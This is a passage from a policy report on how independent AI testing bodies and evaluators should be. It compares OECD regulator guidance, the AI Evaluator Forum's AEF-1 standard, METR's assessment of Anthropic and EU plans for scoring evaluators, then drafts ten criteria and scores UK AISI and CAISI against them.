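### The OECD's guidance on independent regulators

Since 2014 the OECD has published a separate series on the bodies that regulate industries such as energy, telecoms and transport. Like the IAEA and Basel standards, it is about the overseers themselves.

The first publication, *The Governance of Regulators* (2014), sets out seven principles covering a regulator's role, protection from undue influence, governing body, accountability, engagement with outsiders, funding and performance evaluation. It treats arm's-length decision-making as most appropriate where a regulator's decisions strongly affect particular interests and the public needs to see them as impartial. This test suits AI testing bodies because it depends on a decision's effects, so an assessor can apply it to an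 institute whose report might delay a model's release.

The OECD surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries for *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) to find where undue influence can enter. The report calls regulators' contact with companies and ministers "inevitable and desirable", but judging when influence becomes undue is difficult. The government appoints the head of most of the regulators surveyed, and parliament does so in 15% of cases. Only eight use a search committee to hire a new chair, and more than half put no restrictions on the jobs their professional staff take before or after working for them.

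The summary also reports that 88% of the regulators surveyed get their budgets one year at a time, which gives whoever sets the budget a chance to apply pressure every year. *Are regulators the new men in black*, from the London School of Economics' Risk & Regulation, gives the same figure only for regulators whose budgets come from the government. The narrower version is more plausible, since many regulators are funded by fees, and it makes the problem somewhat less common than the OECD's summary implies.

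An AI evaluator that negotiates a new contract for each model is more exposed to pressure than a regulator with an annual budget, because it may face renewal several times a year. A rule that made testers wait a year before joining a frontier developer would be stricter than what most of the surveyed regulators apply to their own professional staff. Such a rule might still be right for AI, where a few companies compete hard for the same experts, but a drafter should be ready to defend it.

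The OECD turned the survey into advice in 2017 with *Creating a Culture of Independence*, which draws on the experience of more than 80 regulators and includes a practical checklist. The guidance has five dimensions: clarity of role, transparency and accountability, financial independence, independence of leadership, and the behaviour of staff. It separates basic measures that every regulator needs from more ambitious ones, much as Basel separates essential from additional criteria. A new institute with 30 staff could reasonably start with the basic measures.

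This guidance is a much better source than the AI Principles. It covers the same kind of organisation as the standard would, addresses pressure from both governments and industry, and is based on evidence about how regulators work. It also covers habits more closely than the IAEA and Basel texts do. The Swiss bank supervisor controlled its own budget but still kept itself understaffed, and a checklist on culture is more likely to catch that kind of problem than a reading of the statute.

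It has weaknesses too. The survey was confidential and the regulators described themselves, so outsiders can't check the answers. The OECD does review individual regulators on request, but it doesn't grade them, and countries can ignore its advice. The most serious gap is that the guidance doesn't deal with a company that stops cooperating, because the regulators in the survey can generally demand information by law. The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016) traces the danger of capture to the relationship between a regulator and the companies it regulates. That danger is greater for a tester that depends on companies to grant access voluntarily.

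### Whether texts for developers can grow into a standard

There is a good case that voluntary principles and commitments like these can gain force. The Basel Committee can't enforce its principles either, but they gained weight because the IMF and the World Bank graded countries against them. The Hiroshima Process went from a set of principles to annual public reports in under two years. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa propose developing it into a common framework for protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a post on the OECD's website, the process's questionnaire has great potential to become a reporting standard. Voluntary promises can also end up in law. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks much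 like those companies promised at Seoul.

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Legislation may be changing companies' behaviour more than the voluntary texts are, since Hersey notes that companies' first Hiroshima reports emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

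The companies also influence how these texts develop. Participants in the first round of reporting strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, because they thought it would penalise honesty and put companies off. A candid company could indeed look worse than an evasive one, but a standard has to let assessors conclude that one body meets it and another doesn't. Version 2.0 also addresses a wider public. Its respondents now include the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school, and a questionnaire that has to suit them is unlikely to gain detailed questions on access to unreleased models.

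The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, sets out the industry's view of outside testing in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The paper describes developers as engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". One function of those assessors is to check whether the developer's own assessment was sound. This work is useful and consistent with everything the companies promised at Seoul, but it lets the developer decide when the tester arrives and how much it sees.

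These texts are voluntary, but the bigger problem is that they are for developers. A developer can promise to let testers publish or to give notice before ending access, and the OECD questionnaire could record each year whether it kept that promise. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, already goes further and sets conditions for outside evaluators. But a developer cannot promise that a minister won't dismiss an institute's head over an unwelcome report, or that an evaluator's staff hold no shares in the companies they test. Those promises have to come from governments and testers.

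## Independence rules already written for AI evaluators

Evaluators have made some promises about their independence, and the European Commission has begun working out how to score them. These rules deal with problems that nuclear and bank regulators rarely have, such as a company deleting passages from a report about itself. Nearly all of the rules concern the developer under test, and they include little about pressure from governments.

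### AEF-1 and its checklist

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve organisations, most of which test AI models or study how to test them. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the non-profit founded and chairs the Forum. On 4 December 2025 the Forum published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. METR staff helped with the text, which METR (2025) describes as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. The Forum's members are therefore writing rules for themselves, much as national regulators do at the IAEA.

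AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, including a checklist that the evaluator fills in. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes the clauses that matter most for independence. Section 2.2 requires that the developer has not exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose any potential conflicts of interest that are relevant to the evaluation. Under two of its numbered prompts, the evaluator reports shares in itself held by a competitor of the developer, and states whether anyone working on the evaluation is simultaneously working for the developer or a direct competitor.

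An evaluator that a developer controls fails section 2.2 of AEF-1, regardless of what it discloses. This is stricter than the Canadian institute's proposal, which would require only disclosure. Under section 2.4, however, an evaluator with a serious conflict of interest can still meet the standard if it discloses the conflict, and readers then have to decide how much it matters.

The Forum's open letter of September 2026 sets out its position on payment, access and publication for evaluators who work inside developers. The letter gives AEF-1's terms as one example of how to standardise such conditions and lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, as early adopters.

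### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a published example of the standard in use. METR investigated whether AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

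METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many test scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

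Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR reports that it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

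This falls far short of a regulator's freedom to publish. Someone outside Anthropic can't check the 80% guess, because much of the evidence that persuaded METR is missing. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. But METR's right to describe the redactions helps readers judge how far to trust each conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, none of the companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Readers can tell from the two statements that the November report relies much more on hidden evidence.

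Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models, mostly to analyse data. METR states on its website that companies have given it access and tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens are valuable to a group that does this work. Adan and colleagues would count them as only partly under the evaluator's control, and that seems right here.

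The best evidence of METR's actual independence comes from its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, in which METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the small sample, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey Anthropic had relied on, and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic still gave METR access for the assessment three months later.

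METR did not soften its position much afterwards, either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. None of this shows how Anthropic would react to a finding that delayed a release, which would harm it much more than criticism of a survey.

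### Past jobs and job offers

Bak-Coleman first objects to AEF-1's question about employment. The checklist covers people who work for the developer and the evaluator at the same time, but not people who left the developer last month, have just finished a consulting contract with it, or are waiting for a job offer from it.

The November assessment is one of Bak-Coleman's examples. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, although an evaluator on the team was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR seems to have disclosed the talks without being required to by the question, since Bak-Coleman's source for them is METR's own disclosures. The fault is in the question, because a less candid evaluator could have answered "No" without mentioning the talks.

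The other examples concern past work. One researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and is credited in the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not list the earlier job. Another researcher consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people and later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that covered OpenAI's model GPT-4o. OpenAI had listed this researcher as a contributor to its own report on that model.

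Scientific and medical journals commonly have a look-back period for competing interests. *PNAS*, a general science journal, counts those that arose in the 48 months before a paper's submission. Bak-Coleman also points to the medical journal *JAMA* and calls such periods completely standard.

This objection is right, and it is the easiest to fix. Counted back from December 2026, a 48-month rule like that of *PNAS* would reach almost exactly to the launch of ChatGPT and cover nearly everyone who worked for a frontier developer during the boom. That is fine for a disclosure rule, because listing an old job takes almost no effort. A ban that broad would be much harder to defend, since evaluators need people who know how developers work. Even Japan's nuclear regulator uses staff on loan from power companies.

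Rules on job offers need to be stricter than rules on past jobs, because someone who hopes to join a company has a reason to please it now, and colleagues may not know. An evaluator could require staff to report any job talks with a frontier developer, and could take them off work on that developer until the talks end. A small team may then lose its best specialist halfway through an eleven-week assessment.

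### Competitors' shares

Section 2.2 covers only control by the developer under test, so it does not prevent a rival from controlling the evaluator. In Bak-Coleman's illustration, OpenAI could control the evaluator that assesses Anthropic while Anthropic controlled the one that assesses OpenAI, and neither arrangement would break section 2.2 on that basis alone. The evaluators would only have to disclose the shares.

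A milder version has already come up. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire, an interpretability company that studies how AI models work internally, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If it still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue as an assessor. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

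For comparison, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write guidelines for treating heart disease, count a relationship with a company as relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with one covered in the guideline. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

That division between advising and voting would suit AI evaluation well. Much of a conflicted specialist's knowledge is technical, such as how to get the best performance from a model, and colleagues can check it. The judgement that a risk is low or a safeguard is good enough is harder to check, and someone without a conflict could make it. A rival's stake in the evaluator also creates a problem that cardiologists' panels mostly don't have. An embedded evaluator sees unreleased products, so the company under test has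 its own reason to object to a competitor among the evaluator's shareholders, and it will probably enforce a rule against such stakes faster than any outside body would.

### Family, donors and future access

Bak-Coleman illustrates the remaining gaps with a fictional example. Andy co-founds an AI company with his sister, and they ask their father to invest. Andy then gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluator with money from his father's charity. While he is assessing the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with shares to match those he gave up. He also worries that a harsh report will mean no further invitations. Bak-Coleman claims that no specific prompt in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts of interest.

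The story is exaggerated, but each tie in it could exist on its own. The general duty in section 2.4 to disclose relevant conflicts has no fixed list, so it might still cover some of these ties. An honest evaluator would probably mention a sister who ran the company. But a checklist exists for cases in which someone would rather not think about the question, so the gaps in its specific prompts matter.

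*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which sets a broader test. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and consider whether, if METR published them, a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This catches conflicts that a drafter forgot to list, such as family ties and job talks. But METR's staff have to imagine how an outsider would react, and they are likely to think better of their colleagues than an outsider would. A standard could keep the test and have someone outside the evaluator apply it.

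Donors are the larger issue. Bak-Coleman's first post maps the links between AI companies, wealthy investors, their charities and the Forum's members. It describes a pattern in which people who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman compares this with an imaginary case in which the companies were BP and Shell and their investors' charity funded the inspectors. The map is not exhaustive. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to build it and asks readers to report errors.

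The comparison is fair about how things look to the public, but it is less useful as a guide to what an evaluator should do, because every source of money has a drawback. Payment from the developer is worse. Government money exposes the evaluator to political influence, as the redirection of the American institute showed. Donors who care enough about AI to pay for its evaluation have often made money in technology. A standard can reasonably require that evaluators name their large donors publicly, that those donors disclose any stakes in AI companies, and that no evaluator would have to close if a single donor left. Bak-Coleman complains in a second post that AEF-1 lets donors keep such stakes undisclosed, so the Forum could meet part of the objection by adding a prompt about them.

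Dependence on future access is the hardest problem to deal with. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 cannot address it at all, and METR's experience suggests that the concern is real. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected the design of the process, its handling of disputes over redactions, and some unflattering claims. An evaluator can therefore satisfy every requirement about shares and jobs and still hold back because it wants to be invited again. Wählisch had described this incentive in the case of UK AISI without a documented example, and METR's admission comes close to being one.

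### The comparison with medicine and the Forum's response

Bak-Coleman also objects to the way the Forum wrote AEF-1. The conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about a page long. AEF-1 has 39 references, nearly all specific to AI and about a third to the authors' own work, and Bak-Coleman finds that it doesn't engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest. The complaint about length is unfair, since AEF-1 also covers access and transparency, which a journal doesn't need to regulate. The complaint about the literature is stronger, since the Forum could have copied the look-back period and the rule on competitors.

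Medicine's independence rules deal well with who the evaluators are but offer less guidance on the terms of their work. They assume that a researcher can get the drug and that an editor decides what to print. An evaluator of an unreleased AI model needs the developer's permission to access it, and often shares decisions about what to publish with the developer.

People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first post, of 28 November 2026, by pointing the author to AEF-1, the Forum's written standard. That prompted a second post five days later, which is useful to a drafter because it tests the standard's clauses against actual cases.

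### The EU's plan to score evaluators

The EU instead puts the duty on developers. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must evaluate them and reduce those risks. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice (2025) commit to having qualified independent external evaluators test such models, in addition to their own testing. They are exempt if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they looked for a suitable evaluator early on and couldn't find one. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access for these evaluators but leaves open what that means in practice.

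Someone therefore has to decide which evaluators are qualified and independent. The AI Office, which has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, began to address this on 12 June with the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). The call invited organisations experienced in evaluating such models, or with a good record of writing about AI governance, to a workshop on the requirements.

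The workshop took place online on 15 July, and the Office published its report on 21 October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* states that the aim is to develop and communicate all or part of a system "for scoring external evaluators on qualification and independence criteria". Evaluators should have expertise in the relevant subject and the skills to assess systemic risks. To be independent, they should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

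The Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 took part. Participants reacted positively overall but raised questions and concerns. They asked for clarifications to the scoring system and offered suggestions, particularly on the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office responded in the workshop and in writing. It describes the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

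The focus on financial and management independence is unsurprising, because these are the areas where scoring requires a cut-off. An evaluator that earns 5% of its income from one developer is in a different position from one that earns 60%, but there is no obvious cut-off between them. New evaluators would find a strict limit hardest to meet, since a small firm's first large client is likely to provide most of its income.

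The way the Office combines the scores will matter as much as the criteria. If it adds qualification and independence together, a highly qualified evaluator with close financial ties to a developer could outscore a competent one with none. A minimum score for each would prevent that. The Office also has to consider that if hardly any evaluators reach the required score, developers can more easily justify testing their models alone under the Code's exception for companies that can't find a suitable evaluator.

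The scheme is the closest thing in AI to an official independence benchmark. A public authority would apply it to named organisations, and it would have legal backing, which the G7 questionnaire lacks. It would be stronger if the Office published the scores with reasons, as Basel assessors do in their detailed reports.

The Office has its own relationships with the evaluators it would score. METR provides it with technical assistance. The Office has also built a Network of Evaluators, whose members took part in one of two earlier workshops and agreed to join. *AI model providers see EU Commission build 'network of evaluators'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported, while the network was forming, that it might become a source of "qualified" reviewers for companies and the Commission to hire. Attending a workshop is no evidence of independence, so the Office would do well to leave membership out of the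 score.

### Whom the EU proposal excludes

The proposal covers evaluators that providers engage. The June call expressly excluded the independent experts whom the Commission may appoint under Article 92(3) of the AI Act to evaluate a model on its behalf. It also excluded the scientific panel, a group of experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models.

Separate draft procedural rules cover the appointed experts. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft would require the Commission to consider shared ownership, governance, management, personnel, resources and contracts when it judges an expert's independence. The expert would have to stay independent for the whole appointment.

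The rule for the scientific panel is the strictest. Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They can't be employed by a provider or have a contract with one, either when they apply or at any time during their term. They must declare their interests publicly, and the Act forbids them to take instructions from anyone in their work for the panel.

| Who evaluates or advises | Who chooses them | Independence rule | Status in December 2026 |
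|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluators under the Code of Practice | The developer | Freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence, which the AI Office would score | Code in use, scoring still a proposal |
| Experts under Article 92(3) | The Commission | Commission considers ownership, governance, management, staff, resources and contracts | Draft rules, after consultation |
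| Scientific panel | The Commission | No job or contract with any AI provider, public declaration of interests | In force |

The panel's rule solves one of the problems that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, because it covers all providers, including the developer's competitors. It shares another problem, because its ban on jobs and contracts applies only from the application onwards. Someone who left a frontier developer the week before could therefore pass, although the declaration of interests might reveal the old job.

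Applying the panel's ban on contracts to evaluators would exclude every evaluator that tests unreleased models, because METR and similar groups have access agreements with developers, which are contracts. The ban works for the panel because its members advise and can rely on the Office's legal powers to get information. A standard for evaluators has to be based on the terms of the contract.

### Evaluators inside the developers

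Embedded evaluators have months of employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents. This gives them a much better view than testing through a programming interface, but it also brings them closer to the people they are assessing.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 sets out five conditions for such work. Its limits on ownership, business ties and payment are the most conventional part. Under the letter's terms, evaluators would also have full editorial control over their reports. Each developer would embed several organisations, which could publicly explain their disagreements with each other or with the company. Evaluators would be able to describe their access and working terms, and to speak directly to the company's board. They would have the same access as the developer's own senior risk assessors, except to the sensitive data of customers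 and other outsiders.

The letter's most original condition is that developers should not retaliate against evaluators for choosing a reasonable method, discovering something or reaching an unflattering conclusion. The signatories want safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding arrangements that give evaluators confidence that the money will continue after a bad report. This only partly answers Bak-Coleman's point about future access, because a developer that quietly chooses a friendlier evaluator next year has not obviously retaliated against anyone.

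Many of the signatories, including the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and Humane Intelligence, lead organisations that evaluate AI or might be hired to do so, and they stand to benefit if developers embed more evaluators. The conditions still seem sound, and most would make evaluators' work harder to influence, but the letter should be read as the evaluators' opening position in a negotiation.

The developers' terms fall somewhat short of full independence. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that six METR staff would have employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope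 and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

OpenAI's choice of four organisations comes closer to meeting the letter's condition on multiple evaluators than Anthropic's terms, which give METR a much better position than other evaluators. If METR missed something at Anthropic, evaluators with less access would have difficulty noticing it.

Both the letter and the terms are weakest on redaction. The letter would allow redactions to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, through a time-limited process. Anthropic's reason for its redactions in the METR assessment, that the information could help competitors, arguably falls under intellectual property. A company could meet the Forum's condition and still remove most of the evidence. A better rule might require the developer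 to give the withheld evidence to someone else who could check the conclusion, such as a second evaluator or a regulator.

The AI Office has also taken up these questions. Another European Commission *Call for participants*, dated 27 November 2026, invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations. The topics include who could grade embedded evaluators, on what grounds a provider might redact or delay a report, and whether a report should indicate what is missing and whether that affects the conclusions. The Office can draw on METR's terms with Anthropic, which already provide for reports to indicate this.

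The January workshop may also discuss rotating individual evaluators and requiring a cooling-off period before people move between a developer and its evaluator. Both practices are familiar from financial auditing. They would suit embedded work especially well, because an evaluator who has worked alongside a company's staff for two years may start to share the company's assumptions even without a financial tie.

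Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers, which would give the embedded role to a public authority. Lena argues that access is necessary but not sufficient, since developers also choose what counts as safe, what makes a test conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as choices. An evaluator who accepts the developer's definition of a passing result has given up some independence before the work starts. The rules on shares, jobs and payments would not catch this, but a rule that evaluators choose their own methods would help.

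### The White House Accord

The American government's commitment on outside auditors is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

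The six companies will choose their auditors before there are minimum standards for the controls that an auditor would presumably examine. They will also hire the auditors themselves, so each could pick a firm that already depends on it for other work. The companies could avoid this problem by asking candidates to complete the AEF-1 checklist and publishing the answers.

### Gaps in the regulators' benchmarks

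The evaluators' rules cover redaction and retaliation by the company being tested, which the IAEA and Basel standards do not. METR's terms and the Forum's letter contain usable wording on both. The statement on whether redactions affected the findings is probably the most valuable item, because a reader can act on it immediately.

AEF-1's condition against control by the developer would not stop a government from controlling the evaluator. The EU's criteria for external evaluators also concern the provider's influence. The Forum's letter protects evaluators from retaliation by the companies they are embedded in, so it would not have helped UK AISI when the White House intervened in September.

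None of these rules binds a state AI institute. AEF-1 is a voluntary standard for independent third-party evaluations, which an institute could choose to follow. The EU proposal covers organisations that a provider engages under the Code. A state institute that tested a model by agreement might arguably be covered, and would rate very well because it takes no money from developers and shares no managers with them. UK AISI and CAISI could both get top marks for financial independence, however much pressure their own governments could put on them.

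State institutes have one protection that AEF-1 lacks. American criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect the finances of a company with which they are negotiating a job. The ban covers CAISI's federal staff, so a CAISI employee who was discussing a job with Anthropic, as one METR evaluator was, would generally have had to step aside.

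## Drafting the criteria and scoring three bodies against them

The ten draft criteria below combine the regulators' benchmarks with the evaluators' rules to cover pressure from both governments and the companies being tested. The marks for UK AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office are this report's own illustration, and no official body has adopted the criteria or the marks.

### Ten criteria and where they come from

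| Criterion | Draft wording | Origin | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal basis | A law sets the body's task, and only the legislature can change it. | IAEA Requirement 3, Basel Principle 1 | Reworded |
| 2. Head | Published terms give the head a fixed term, list the grounds for removal and oblige the government to publish its reason. | Basel Principle 2 | Reworded |
| 3. Funding | A public budget covers at least three years. No company under test contributes, and no department that promotes AI decides the amount. | IAEA guide GSG-12, Basel Principle 2 | Reworded |
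| 4. No conflicting duty | Neither the body nor its parent department has a duty to promote AI. | IAEA Requirement 4 and paragraph 2.9 | Unchanged |
| 5. Staff interests | Published rules keep staff off work on a company in which they hold a stake, with which they are discussing a job, or which has lent them to the body. The rules also restrict later moves to that company. | IAEA paragraph 2.10, Basel Principle 2, debate over AEF-1 | Reworded |
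| 6. Access | A law, or a published agreement covering future models, gives access that the company cannot end at will. | None in the older benchmarks | New |
| 7. Control of tests | The body chooses its models and methods. Ministers may set priorities in public, and the company has no veto. | Basel Principle 2 | Reworded |
| 8. Publication | Published rules let the body report findings without the consent of the company or a minister, and oblige it to disclose when it has left something out. | METR's terms, the AI Evaluator Forum's letter | New |
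| 9. Direct reporting | A public rule lets the head report straight to the head of government or the legislature. | IAEA paragraph 2.8 | Unchanged |
| 10. Outside review | Reviewers from outside the body and its parent department judge its independence at fixed intervals and publish the result. | IAEA and Basel reviews | Unchanged |

Three criteria apply to any public body, whether or not it has legal powers: the ban on promotional duties, the direct line to the top of government, and outside review. The rewording of other criteria mostly removes the assumption that the body is a regulator with its own statute. The criteria on access and publication are new, since regulators rarely have to negotiate either.

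The draft avoids vague words such as "adequate" and "undue". Instead of "adequate resources", it requires a budget that covers at least three years, which anyone can check. This makes scoring easier, but a tester with a secure budget that is far too small would pass. The three-year threshold is also a judgement call. In the OECD's 2016 survey, most regulators that depended on government funding received it one year at a time, so they would fail.

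The list leaves out Basel's protection against lawsuits, which a drafter should put back if the standard also covers private evaluators.

Each criterion gets one of four marks:

- **Met:** public documents satisfy every part of it.
- **Partly met:** they satisfy some of it, or the body already behaves this way without a rule that obliges it to.
- **Not met:** public documents or press reports show that the body falls short.
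- **No public evidence:** the document that would settle the question, such as an employment contract, is not public.

### UK AISI

The British government created the institute in November 2023 with a policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute fails on legal basis because a policy paper doesn't bind later ministers. It spent its first years in that department, but in July 2026 the prime minister moved it to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

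UK AISI was never separate from its department either. In its last annual report, DSIT (2026) named two functionally independent units, the Government Office for Science and the Regulatory Horizons Council, but not UK AISI. The institute was also missing from the list of executive agencies and other public bodies in an accountability statement that DSIT (2026) published the same day. Authority over a directorate like UK AISI ran from the permanent secretary, the department's top official, through the directors general.

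The founding paper promised "external evaluations independent of commercial pressures" but made no such promise about political ones. When the institute was formed in 2023, DSIT usefully left the search for new uses of AI in the public sector with its policy staff rather than with the institute. The institute still has no duty to promote AI, but its new parent does, so the institute partly meets the criterion on conflicting duties.

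Some of the institute's staff have worked on both sides of that boundary. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI, a role that included work on economic growth. Leung then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Taskforce's brief includes pursuing AI's opportunities for growth. Security advice to such a group is valuable, but the adviser role gives a senior figure at the institute a second loyalty.

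AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. In 2023 the government promised to maintain annual funding for the rest of the decade if the institute could show it still needed the money. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute is generously funded but only partly meets the funding criterion, because the promise is conditional and its parent department promotes AI.

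An assessor should also watch the UK's new national biosecurity laboratory. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for it. The laboratory is separate from UK AISI, but the companies that the institute tests will be supporting another part of the government's work on AI risk.

No public document sets a term for the institute's director or lists grounds for removal. The director, Henry de Zoete, presumably has a contract, which may cover both, so the right mark is "no public evidence". The rules on staff interests are easier to find. Civil servants have to apply for permission before taking some outside jobs, in some cases for up to two years after leaving. But in 2023 DSIT thanked companies that had offered to lend staff to the institute, and it planned further secondments.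 Secondees could be the quickest way for the institute to learn how a frontier developer works, but without a published rule on what they may test, the institute only partly meets the criterion.

A dispute at another British agency suggests that the general rules may not be enough. Matt Clifford, the chair of the research funder ARIA, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the science committee called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal, in which the person steps aside from particular decisions. A standard for AI testers needs to answer that question in writing, because someone who joins a developer while helping to run the institute that tests it could hardly step aside from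 enough decisions.

The institute clearly fails on access. In July DSIT reported that it had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers and had tested more than 30 advanced models. By late September Anthropic had not given it Mythos 5.1, which the company announced as available only to certain American organisations, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Kelly reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute regained access in October, but the agreements had not prevented the gap.

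The institute scores "partly met" on control of tests. Its founding paper let it adjust its own activities within its mission, and it publishes a research agenda. But DSIT announced the access agreements without giving their terms, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer may limit what the testers try. The institute also scores "partly met" on publication, because in 2023 DSIT wanted companies to let the institute share results "as appropriate" without specifying who would decide what was appropriate.

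In practice the institute publishes a good deal. Its Frontier AI Trends Report covers progress across many models, and in late 2024 it published joint tests with its American counterpart of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The AI Security Institute also found that two recent Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. That study is weak evidence of how freely the institute would write about a company that gives it access to its models, because anyone can test a model with downloadable weights without the developer's permission. A better measure would be how many of the 30 or more models it has tested have their own public report, including the unflattering ones.

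The best evidence for direct reporting is a letter about the growing risks of AI that the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. Burnham's office published it the next day. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham had asked the institute to publish it. The institute can report directly to the top of government, but this depends on a prime minister who wants to hear bad news and let others read it. Because no rule guarantees this, the institute only partly meets the criterion.

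It also partly meets the criterion on outside review. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the British framework in 2026 and published its findings, but no one has to repeat the review at fixed intervals.

### CAISI

The American centre scores much worse, mainly because its position depends on the current administration. It fails on legal basis because it had no statute as of June 2026. It also fails on funding because it depends on money that Congress votes each year, and its early budget was small, with Congress allowing up to $10 million for the institute in 2024.

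The centre's mission includes a duty that conflicts with its role as a tester. When the Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025, it told the new centre to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That may be a reasonable job for some part of the Commerce Department, but a harsh report by the centre on an American model could help the foreign regulators it is supposed to resist.

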